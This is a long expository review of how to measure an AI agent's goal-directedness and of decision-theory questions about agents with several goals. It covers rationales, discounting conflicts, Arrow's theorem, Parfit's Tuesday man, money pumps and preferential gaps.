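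The last row of the table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. An agent that is reliably bad at an objective scores as high as one that is reliably good at it, because both are predictable. As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. The cheese-avoiding objective would then score −0.37. In effect, this adds the normative assumption that agents usually do better than chance at what they want.

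With MEG, the observer can avoid the empty construction by leaving the agent's own acts out of the utility function. If the utility function could depend on those acts, every agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score, including the twitching robot. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

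An observer who has no particular objective in mind can search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score, but the winner may not be the agent's real objective. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and tested an optimal policy for each width. The score for the true objective fell as the goal got easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting objective stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one did.

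An observer can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose the mouse's turns affect its hunger only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the final objective, if we allow any utility function over each. We therefore can't tell from a high score for cheese whether the mouse values cheese for its own sake.

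### Is goal-directedness objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples concern agents that cannot affect the result. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. The same is true if, instead of cheese, the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

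MEG gives zero in both cases because every option has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when every possible behaviour scores zero, zero is also the highest possible score. They are right, but this is only a minor problem if the score is read as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. Watching a mouse in a maze without cheese, for example, gives us no evidence about whether it likes cheese.

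Their point about granularity is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may or may not accept cream cheese, or cheese tomorrow. If we have tested the mouse only with yellow cheese, "get the cheese" and "get something yellow" predict the same turns and both score 0.37. We can separate these two by putting the cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other. Both turns now lead to something yellow, so "get something yellow" scores zero. If the mouse still chooses the cheese 90% of the time, "get the cheese" still scores 0.37. Experiments like this can narrow the list of candidates, but never to one, because there will always be other objectives that our tests have not separated.

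Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method treats everything except the observed agent as part of the environment. This becomes a problem if two mice in the maze are competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the smell, it has to decide whether its rival has a poor nose or is bluffing, and the rival may be reasoning about it in turn. The known methods for solving such problems take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows, so the calculations soon become unmanageable. This doesn't affect the mouse alone in its corridor, but it is a good reason to doubt scores from real settings with many agents.

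Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it, rather than a property of the system itself. The score does seem to describe a relation, but a relation can be objective. Two observers who agree on the candidate objective, the options and the situations will calculate the same score for the mouse, whatever they think about the minds of mice. They use their judgement earlier, when they choose which objectives to test and in which situations. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

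### Looking inside the agent

If behaviour leaves too many candidates, an observer might look for the goal inside the agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) considers how many times more likely a policy is to arise when someone picks a random reward function and solves for a good policy than when someone picks a policy at random. Xu and Rivera then train a classifier to estimate ratios of this kind, using the networks' internal activity in the case of language models. A high ratio suggests that a system is pursuing some objective, but doesn't identify which one.

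Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that this is because very different sets of weights can carry out the same task. But they tested only simple networks and examined only raw weights, so their results don't show what researchers could learn from a network's activity while it runs.

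*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves through grid mazes to a goal square. In some mazes the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. An observer who saw only these runs couldn't tell whether the agent valued the key only for opening the door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The agent evidently had some tendency to seek the key even when it had no use for it, although it nearly always reached the goal in the maze without a door.

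The team also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. They used these to recover a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the agent's moves broadly fitted it. The map helps distinguish a different goal from a false belief, which behaviour alone may not do. An agent that walks away from the goal may want something else, or may be wrong about where the goal is. If we can read its map, we can judge the move by the agent's own beliefs. But the map doesn't reveal what the agent wants, because agents with different goals can have the same map.

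A different kind of test from 2026 checks whether a system keeps to a goal that someone has given it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, the Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law about intent. Part of it grades how stable a system's goal is when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. A system that only reacts is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily redirected is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is at level 2. The test fixes the goal in advance instead of searching for the system's objective, so a system that steadily pursues some other goal could still get a low grade.

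## Can an agent serve each of its goals well and still contradict itself?

MEG and similar measures score one candidate objective at a time, but people usually have several goals. Each of a person's choices may serve one of those goals well, even though no single utility function could explain all the choices together.

Suppose a donor receives a bonus and can give all of it, half of it, or a few pounds to charity. The donor scores each option for morality and for self-interest.

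| Option | Morality | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| a: give everything | 10 | 1 |
| b: give half | 7 | 5 |
| c: give a few pounds | 2 | 8 |

The donor chooses the most moral option on the menu unless that option scores below 3 for self-interest. In that case, the donor chooses purely by self-interest. Kalai and colleagues describe this kind of procedure in their paper on choice functions.

When the menu contains only b and c, the most moral option is b. It scores 5 for self-interest, so the donor picks it and gives half. When option a is added, it becomes the most moral option, but it scores only 1 for self-interest. The donor therefore switches to self-interest and picks c, giving only a few pounds. Adding a more generous option has made the donor less generous. These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the donor picks b from the smaller menu but c from the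 full one, where b is still available.

Yet each choice is the best available by one of the donor's goals. Kalai and colleagues call a ranking that explains some of an agent's choices a rationale. Ranking by morality (a, b, c) explains the donor's choice of b over c, and ranking by self-interest (c, b, a) explains the choices from the other three menus. Kalai and colleagues propose measuring how far an agent is from having a single objective by the smallest number of rationales that can explain all of the agent's choices. A consistent agent needs one, while the donor and the diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are on the menu each need two.

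Switching between goals doesn't always lead to contradiction. Suppose the donor thinks small gestures are pointless, and follows morality only if some option on the menu scores at least 8 on morality. The donor then gives everything whenever that is possible, and otherwise gives as little as possible. A single ranking (a, c, b) explains all these choices, because the donor always prefers an option that scores at least 8 to one that doesn't. Under the original procedure, the donor never gives everything, but having that option changes which goal the donor uses to compare b with c.

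### How many rationales are too many?

An observer who allows enough rationales can explain any choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rationales are always enough for N options. To see why, pick an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu, and call it s. For every other option x, write a ranking with x first, s second and the rest in any order. This gives N − 1 rankings. If the agent picks some x other than s from a menu, the ranking headed by x explains the choice. If the agent picks s, the menu isn't the full one, so it lacks at least one option x. The ranking headed by that x puts s second, so s is the highest-ranked option on the menu.

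For the donor, who doesn't choose b from the full menu, we can take b as s. The construction then produces the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a. These are the donor's rankings by morality and by self-interest, but we found them without knowing anything about either. The same two rankings can explain 16 of the 24 possible choice functions for three options. The donor's choices are therefore very weak evidence of a conflict between conscience and self-interest. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) makes the same objection to the method in general, that one set of rationales can explain quite different behaviour.

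Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than the maximum of N − 1 rationales tends to zero. Suppose N − 2 rankings were enough. We can always adjust them so that no two have the same option at the top, which leaves at least two options that top none of them. Call these p and q, where p beats q in no more than half the rankings. The agent can never pick p from a menu that contains p, q and the top option of every ranking in which p beats q, because every ranking places either q or its own top option above p.

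With 20 options, at least 512 menus fit this description, and an agent choosing at random is very unlikely to avoid p on all of them. Even after we allow for all possible choices of p, q and top options, the proof implies that fewer than 0.2% of choice functions for 20 options need fewer than 19 rationales.

This matters for anyone who explains erratic behaviour by hidden goals. If an agent's choices among 20 options can be explained by two goals, that is informative, because random choices would hardly ever fit so few. An explanation that needs 19 goals has almost one per option, so it tells us little beyond the choices themselves. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* argues that the measure does little to distinguish choice functions when there are many options, because most of them get the maximum score. That is true, but it matters less if the observer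 only wants to know whether an agent's behaviour is simpler than chance would produce.

The number of rationales may also differ from the number of goals an agent really has. The two match for a recruiting officer who always hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants, because the officer needs one rationale per field. But Kalai and colleagues show that the tea-party guest who takes the second-largest of N slices of cake needs log₂ N rationales, rounded up, which is four for 16 slices and ten for 1,000. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale needs at least 41 rationales for 100 candidates. Both follow one simple policy. The count is misleading because the method assumes that a single rationale settles each choice, whereas the guest balances cake against manners every time.

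Finding the smallest set of rationales can be hard too. Apesteguia and Ballester proved in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (2007) that the task is NP-complete if the record may cover any collection of menus. Roughly, this means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that computer scientists regard as intractable. If the agent is consistent, however, finding its one ranking is easy.

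In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) treat an agent with several goals as a group of selves, each with its own utility function. All the goals can contribute to the same choice through a rule that combines these functions in a way that can depend on the available options. Ambrus and Rozen find that even an observer who knows the rule usually can't test the theory unless the number of selves is limited.

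An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that, outside exceptional cases, an observer needs at most five "reasons" to explain each "mistake". A reason is one self's utility function, and mistakes are, roughly, violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result assumes scale-invariance, which roughly means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't affect the choices. Under that assumption, 50 hidden goals are enough to explain any ten mistakes. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are, which they can't get from the choices themselves.

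### Goals with different discount rates

The donor changes goals from one menu to another. An agent that never changes the weight it gives each goal can also contradict itself if some of its goals concern the near future more than others.

Suppose a person values money for fun and for security, and weights the two equally. Fun loses half its value for each year of delay, so its discount factor is 0.5. The discount factor for security is 0.9. The person can have 1 unit of money at some date, or 1.4 units a year later.

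A person with only one of these goals would never change their mind. Judged by fun alone, the later sum is worth 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times as much as the earlier one, however far off both are, so the person should always take the earlier sum. Judged by security alone, the later sum is worth 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 times as much, so the person should always wait. But if we average the two values, the better choice depends on how far off the sums are.

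| Years until the earlier sum | Value of 1 unit | Value of 1.4 units a year later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.383 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.742 | Wait |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.980 | Take 1 unit |

For five years the person plans to wait, but then takes the money as soon as it is available. Five years ahead, fun is discounted so heavily that waiting lowers its value by only 0.009, while raising the value of security by 0.154. On the day, waiting lowers the value of fun by 0.30 and raises the value of security by only 0.26.

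In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give a similar example about a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The couple add up their utilities and prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer the 15 units, by 13.35 to 13. Jackson and Yariv argue that any method of combining preferences will be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one member of the group. In their experiments, participants chose payments on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, meaning they were less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

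Jackson and Yariv suggest that conflicting motives within one person could explain why individuals often show the same bias. This is plausible, but the bias alone can't confirm it, because someone with only one goal would make the same choices if their discount rate were higher for short delays than for long ones.

The contradiction can leave an agent worse off when the same choice comes up every day. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that must either work or play each day. A day's play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing every day has a total value of 1.00, and working every day has a value of 3.00. The best plan is to play today and work every day from tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20. Playing for two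 days before working is worth slightly less, at 3.18. So the agent plays today. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each goal, and the combination of them, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for every goal, and that its preferences about tomorrow will not change when tomorrow comes. No method of combining goals can meet all these conditions if it must work for goals with any discount factors and give every goal some influence.

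The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the values for each goal, with fixed weights. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, and the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Everything from tomorrow onwards has weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ in today's calculation, but w₁ and w₂ in tomorrow's. The two calculations can agree about every possible future only if both pairs of weights have the same ratio, which requires γ₁ = γ₂.

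### Letting the weights change

An agent can avoid this contradiction by changing the weights as time passes. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's result combines two requirements. Time consistency means that the best plan today will still be the best plan tomorrow. Time invariance means that the agent ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. When discount factors differ, a weighted sum that gives every goal some weight can't have both properties. It can still be time-consistent if each goal's weight is multiplied every period by that goal's own discount factor.

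For the person choosing between 1 unit and 1.4, the weights start at 50% each and, after five years of shrinking, are about 5% for fun and 95% for security. When the earlier sum becomes available, waiting is better by 1.23 to 1, so the person sticks to the plan. Pitis reaches the same rule for the agent that works or plays. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, compared with 2.68 for another day of play followed by work, so the agent starts work as planned.

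The drawback of this solution is that an agent's choice depends on when it started planning, because its preferences on the first day in effect decide all its later choices. Two people with the same goals can therefore respond differently to the same offer today. One has known about the offer for five years and waits for the 1.4 units, while the other has just heard about it and takes the 1 unit. The weight on fun also keeps falling, and after 20 years it is less than one part in 100,000.

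Pitis considers this too rigid, and proposes moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. This makes the agent more flexible but slightly less consistent. In one numerical example, the agent's tastes change over ten days, until it values play only as an occasional break. If it holds itself to the first day's preferences, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. If it ignores its earlier preferences, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. If it keeps 90% of the carried-over weight at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105, so the agent can adapt to its new tastes while losing little of the original plan's value.

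### When fixed weights are enough

Fixed weights work if all the goals have the same discount factor. If it were 0.7 for both fun and security, the later sum would always be worth 0.98 times as much as the earlier one, so the person would take the earlier sum however far off both sums were.

They also work for choices made at a single time, such as the donor's. A weighted sum gives each option one number, whatever else is on the menu, so it always produces a single ranking. With equal weights on morality and self-interest, giving everything scores 5.5, giving half scores 6 and giving a few pounds scores 5, so the donor would give half whenever that was possible. The donor prefers half to a few pounds only if the weight on morality is more than 0.375 (with the rest on self-interest), and a few pounds to half only if it is less. The original donor had one preference on the small menu and the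 opposite preference on the full menu, so no fixed weights can reproduce both choices.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone whose preferences are summed agrees about the probabilities. This is often false of a group, but easier to accept for the goals of one agent, which can use the same beliefs for all of them.

### Goals that supply only rankings

A weighted sum needs numerical scores, but sometimes an agent knows only how its options rank on each criterion. Suppose someone is comparing three flats. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on size, and C, A, B on location. If the person prefers whichever flat is better on more criteria, A beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and location. The person's overall preferences therefore form a cycle, even though the ranking on each criterion is consistent.

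The mathematician Kenneth May used this idea in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) to explain why people's preferences seemed to be circular in experiments. He argued that we should expect such circles when people judge by many criteria. Researchers dispute how often the circles really occur. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals. Butler and Pogrebna then designed lotteries to produce circles, and found in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) that a circle could be the most common pattern of preference.

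Perhaps the person could avoid the circle by combining the rankings in a better way. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method meets five conditions when there are more than two options. Arrow was thinking of voters, but the conditions can be restated for the criteria of one agent:

- The method works for any rankings the criteria might give.
- It always produces an overall ranking, with no circles.
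- If one option is better than another by every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- No single criterion always decides the matter.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral values within one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains part of her argument: voters can change how they rank the same options, but a moral criterion's ranking of them is fixed, so a method for weighing moral reasons doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings. This seems right, so an agent with fixed criteria may find a method that suits them. But ranking the three flats by majority still doesn't help the person choosing between them, because that person's actual rankings are the ones that cause the trouble.

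Dropping the last condition allows methods such as the Borda count, which awards points for position. Suppose a person ranks four flats A, C, D, B by rent, and B, A, C, D by both size and location. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, A gets 10 points and B gets 9, so the person chooses A. If someone else takes C and D, and the person ranks A and B again with two points for first place and one for last, B wins by 5 to 4. Removing C and D has changed the choice between A and B, which breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, just as the donor did.

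Grading can avoid this. If the person grades each flat as good, acceptable or poor on rent, size and location, then ranks the flats by their middle grade, the method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But "good" must mean much the same for rent as for size. If the grading standards can differ too much, a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strong each preference is does not remove the impossibility unless the strengths can also be compared with one another. The person looking for a flat may be able to compare them by deciding how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth. The donor would have to decide how much self-interest to give up for a point of morality, and the floor of 3 doesn't determine how much.

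## Does rationality place any demands on the goals themselves?

So far we have taken an agent's goals as given and asked how well its choices serve them, not whether the donor ought to care about morality or whether counting buttons is a sensible way to rank the world. Critics of this neutrality raise two objections. One is that some goals are irrational whatever else the agent wants. The other is that an agent's goals, whatever they are, must fit together.

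### Hume on reason and passion

The neutral view is usually attributed to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that someone can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on their finger, or knowingly prefer a smaller good for themselves to a larger one, without going against reason.

Hume's argument starts from a difference between beliefs and passions, his word for desires and emotions. A belief represents something, so it can be true or false, but a person's anger no more represents the world than their thirst or height does. Hume thought reason only discovers what is true or false, so it can't contradict a passion. A passion can rest on a mistake, such as fear of a burglar when the noise was the cat, or someone can choose means that won't satisfy it. People then call the passion unreasonable,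 but Hume held that the fault lies in the judgement.

Many philosophers credit Hume with instrumentalism, the view that reason can criticise means but never ends. Millgram (1995) argues in *Was Hume a Humean?* that Hume's position was more radical. If Hume's arguments work, they show that reasoning never leads to practical conclusions, even about means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still has no inclination to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call this irrational, but on Millgram's reading Hume would not. Other scholars still defend the traditional reading.

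If Millgram is right, Hume rejected even the claim that rationality is relative to an objective. This more radical view is hard to accept. Kolodny and Brunero (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, discuss John Broome's example of a guest in a burning hotel. The guest wants to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. The guest has no false beliefs, so Hume could find nothing to criticise. An instrumentalist can say that the guest failed to take the only available means of staying alive.

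### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued against neutrality by imagining a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone would. Yet he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, knowing that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

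Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational. The man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will fall on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Parfit objects to concern that stops at an arbitrary line, not to strange desires as such. He accepts a whim to have parsley on the moon, and he allows that someone might sensibly choose the worse pain as a penance or to toughen themselves up.

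Parfit gives two more examples. One man cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so he would rather have three weeks of pain 13 months from now than two weeks of pain 11 months from now. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of him, but nothing to victims a quarter of a mile further out. These are crude versions of common attitudes, though nobody has exactly these. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the Tuesday man with people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse.

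Parfit can accept that the Tuesday operation is the best choice by the man's own objective. On the theory he favours, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires, leaving aside any irrational ones. He therefore assesses both how well an act serves a person's desires and whether those desires are rational.

### Replies on behalf of the Tuesday man

An instrumentalist can explain part of what seems wrong without criticising the man's ends. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Sunday he pays £5 to exchange it for the painful one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, now dreading the pain, he pays £50 to change back. He ends up with his original appointment and £55 less. If he prefers more money to less, he has done badly by his own standards, much like the agent who always plans to start work tomorrow.

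This doesn't cover a man who stays indifferent even on Tuesday itself. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that such a man no longer seems irrational once we picture him in detail. On Tuesdays he is like a monk who feels the heat of burning coals but is not distressed by it, so he hardly suffers. Richard Chappell discusses her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

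Chappell replies with a test in which the man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both inflicted by a machine. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays; he just didn't normally suffer then. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell says, he seems as irrational as ever. The test isolates the attitude that Parfit had in mind, but the verdict on someone who chooses Tuesday still rests on intuition, and an instrumentalist can reject it.

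Another reply is that nobody would keep such a desire after learning all the facts and thinking clearly. Parfit answers that if "thinking clearly" excludes the desire by definition, the instrumentalist has already judged it irrational. If the reply is instead a prediction, it may be false, and a complete theory would still have to say what is wrong with anyone who kept the desire.

James Dreier defends instrumentalism differently, arguing that means–end reasoning is special because someone who never engages in it can't respond to reasons at all. Giving them the extra goal of taking the means to their goals wouldn't help, because they wouldn't take the means to that goal either. This seems right, but Kolodny and Brunero point out that it doesn't establish which reasons people have. Someone may need means–end reasoning to act on any reason and still have reasons that don't come from their desires.

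### Kant and the poisoner

Immanuel Kant thought that some requirements of reason apply to everyone, whatever their goals. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test", from categorical ones, such as "help someone who is drowning nearby". A person who gives up on law school no longer has a reason to take the test, but must still help the drowning person.

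Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues that instrumental rationality can't stand alone, because an end gives us a reason to take the means only if we have a reason to pursue that end. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call her position constructivism. On this view, the principles of practical reason bind us because anyone who acts as a rational agent is already committed to them, not because they describe facts independent of us.

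Instrumentalists can answer that a demand for coherence can apply even when the ends are bad. In one of Kant's examples, a poisoner intends to kill someone and knows what that will take. On one interpretation, reason requires the poisoner either to intend the means or to drop the plan, and coherence alone doesn't favour either. We can therefore criticise a poisoner who keeps the plan but won't buy the poison, without implying that anyone has a reason to commit murder. Korsgaard also holds that to will an end is to see it as good in some way. Kolodny and Brunero object that people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in, and can still pursue them well or badly.

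If Kant was right, a fully rational agent would help the drowning person whatever else it wanted, and we could predict some of its conduct from its rationality alone. But efficient choices alone don't show that an agent is rational in this wider sense. A poisoner who measures the dose perfectly shows skill in pursuing a goal, which is all that decision theorists usually mean by "rational".

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan raises a different worry, that philosophers see means and ends in too many places. Suppose you knock before entering a friend's room because you respect their privacy. Knocking is what respecting their privacy amounts to here, not a means of increasing the amount of respected privacy in the world. If so, an assessor may sometimes have to judge a choice against a value it honours instead of an outcome it brings about, but the assessor still needs to know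 which value that is.

### Money pumps

Parfit also thought that a set of desires can be irrational even if no single desire in it is. His example was preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A critic can therefore object to a combination of goals without objecting to any one of them.

The usual argument for it is the money pump, which the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published in 1955. A money pump would work on Herb, the investor with odd feelings about company names, because he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Suppose he starts with a Fiat share and £100, and will pay £1 each time to swap his share for one he prefers.

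| Offer | Herb gives up | Herb receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fiat share and £1 | Volkswagen share | £99 |
| 2 | Volkswagen share and £1 | Renault share | £98 |
| 3 | Renault share and £1 | Fiat share | £97 |

Herb has made three trades, each of which he wanted, and has lost £3. The trader can then start again. In the version in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), only the last trade has a cost, but that is enough to leave the victim worse off.

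An obvious reply is that Herb should look ahead. Suppose he knows about all three offers and knows that they will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can then reason backwards from the last offer. He would accept the third offer if he reached it, so accepting the second would leave him with the Fiat share and £97. He prefers the Volkswagen share and £99, so he will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets him a Volkswagen share for £1, which he wants, so he makes that trade and no others.

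But a cleverer trader can beat this reasoning. Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works against people who look ahead in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Looking ahead in that case meant assuming that one would go on choosing rationally even after having made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present one that avoids this doubtful assumption. A sequence of this kind has three stages, and Herb now starts with no shares:

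1. Herb can buy a Fiat share for £1, which ends the sequence, or wait.
2. He can take a Renault share for nothing, which ends the sequence, or wait.
3. He can take either a Volkswagen share or a Fiat share for nothing.

At the last stage Herb would take the Volkswagen share. The second stage would therefore be a choice between Renault and Volkswagen, and he would take Renault. So at the first stage he is really choosing between a Fiat share for £1 and a free Renault share. He prefers Fiat by more than £1, so he pays. If he had waited, he could have had the same Fiat share for free.

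Herb could still escape by resolving at the start to wait for the free Fiat share and sticking to that plan. He would then have to turn down the Volkswagen share at the last stage, even though he prefers it. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute person in this way, but argues that rationality doesn't require resolve, because rationality applies to each action separately, not to a whole course of action. He also questions whether being open to exploitation necessarily proves irrationality.

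Even if it is, the proof depends on what Herb wants. Like the agent that paid pennies to swap fruit, he has lost out only if he cares about the money and doesn't enjoy the trading. The argument also gives Herb a reason to have some consistent objective but not any particular one, since dropping any of his three preferences would break the circle.

### Goals that an agent cannot compare

Like circular preferences, preferences with gaps don't fit one utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. This person may be indifferent between the two, or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If the person choosing between the egg and the album still has no preference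 when a dollar is added to the egg, they have a preferential gap, which violates the axiom of completeness.

Gaps allow a money pump too. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet they have lost a dollar.

Thornley replies that the person's preferences allow these trades but don't compel them. The person can avoid the loss by never choosing an option they think is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, they would refuse the egg without it and keep the album.

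This policy never forces people to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they know in advance what the offers will be. Suppose someone turned down A earlier and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would force them to act against their preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which is worse than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, and someone who knew that both later options would be worse than A would have taken A in the first place. Herb, however, can avoid paying for the Fiat share only by turning down a share he likes better.

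### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley uses this policy in a wider argument. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no such way. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them shows this.

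| Theorem | What it shows | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern; Savage | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorem | An agent can be led into bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | It limits beliefs, not preferences |
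| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Money-pump arguments do concern dominated strategies, but they aren't theorems about all agents, because they rely on assumptions about how an agent will choose, including that it won't follow Thornley's policy. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson presents pumps he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a weaker case for continuity. Thornley points out that the pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they lose their force if an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences.

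One response is that a good argument is enough if there is no theorem. The sequence that caught Herb used only strict preferences, so an agent with gaps elsewhere in its preferences has the same reason to avoid circular ones. This argument is harder to extend to the rest of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, and end up two pence poorer than if it had picked A at once. But if it knows about these offers, it can foresee this outcome and take A at the start.

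Another response is that the policy makes choices depend on the past. Two people own identical wedding albums and have the same preferences. One gave up an egg and a dollar for the album, and the other inherited it. If each is offered an egg for the album, the first must refuse but the second may accept. Anyone who thinks a rational choice should depend only on what is still available will object. The policy can also be impossible to follow when offers come as a surprise. If the first person loses the album and must then choose between an egg and nothing, both options are worse than the egg and dollar they gave up. Thornley would blame a loss like this on ignorance, not on the preferences. That seems fair, although real agents often don't know what they will be offered next.

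The most serious challenge to gaps in preferences comes from gambles rather than trades. Suppose someone can't compare apples with oranges, and prefers one bag of fruit to another only if it has at least as many of each and more of one. They can have one apple and one orange for certain, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. They prefer neither prize to the mixed bag, because each lacks a fruit that the bag contains. But the usual theory of incomplete preferences, which keeps the independence axiom, values a gamble at its average contents, here one and a half apples and one and a half oranges, so the person should prefer the coin toss. They would then be choosing a gamble when they don't prefer any of its prizes to what they gave up.

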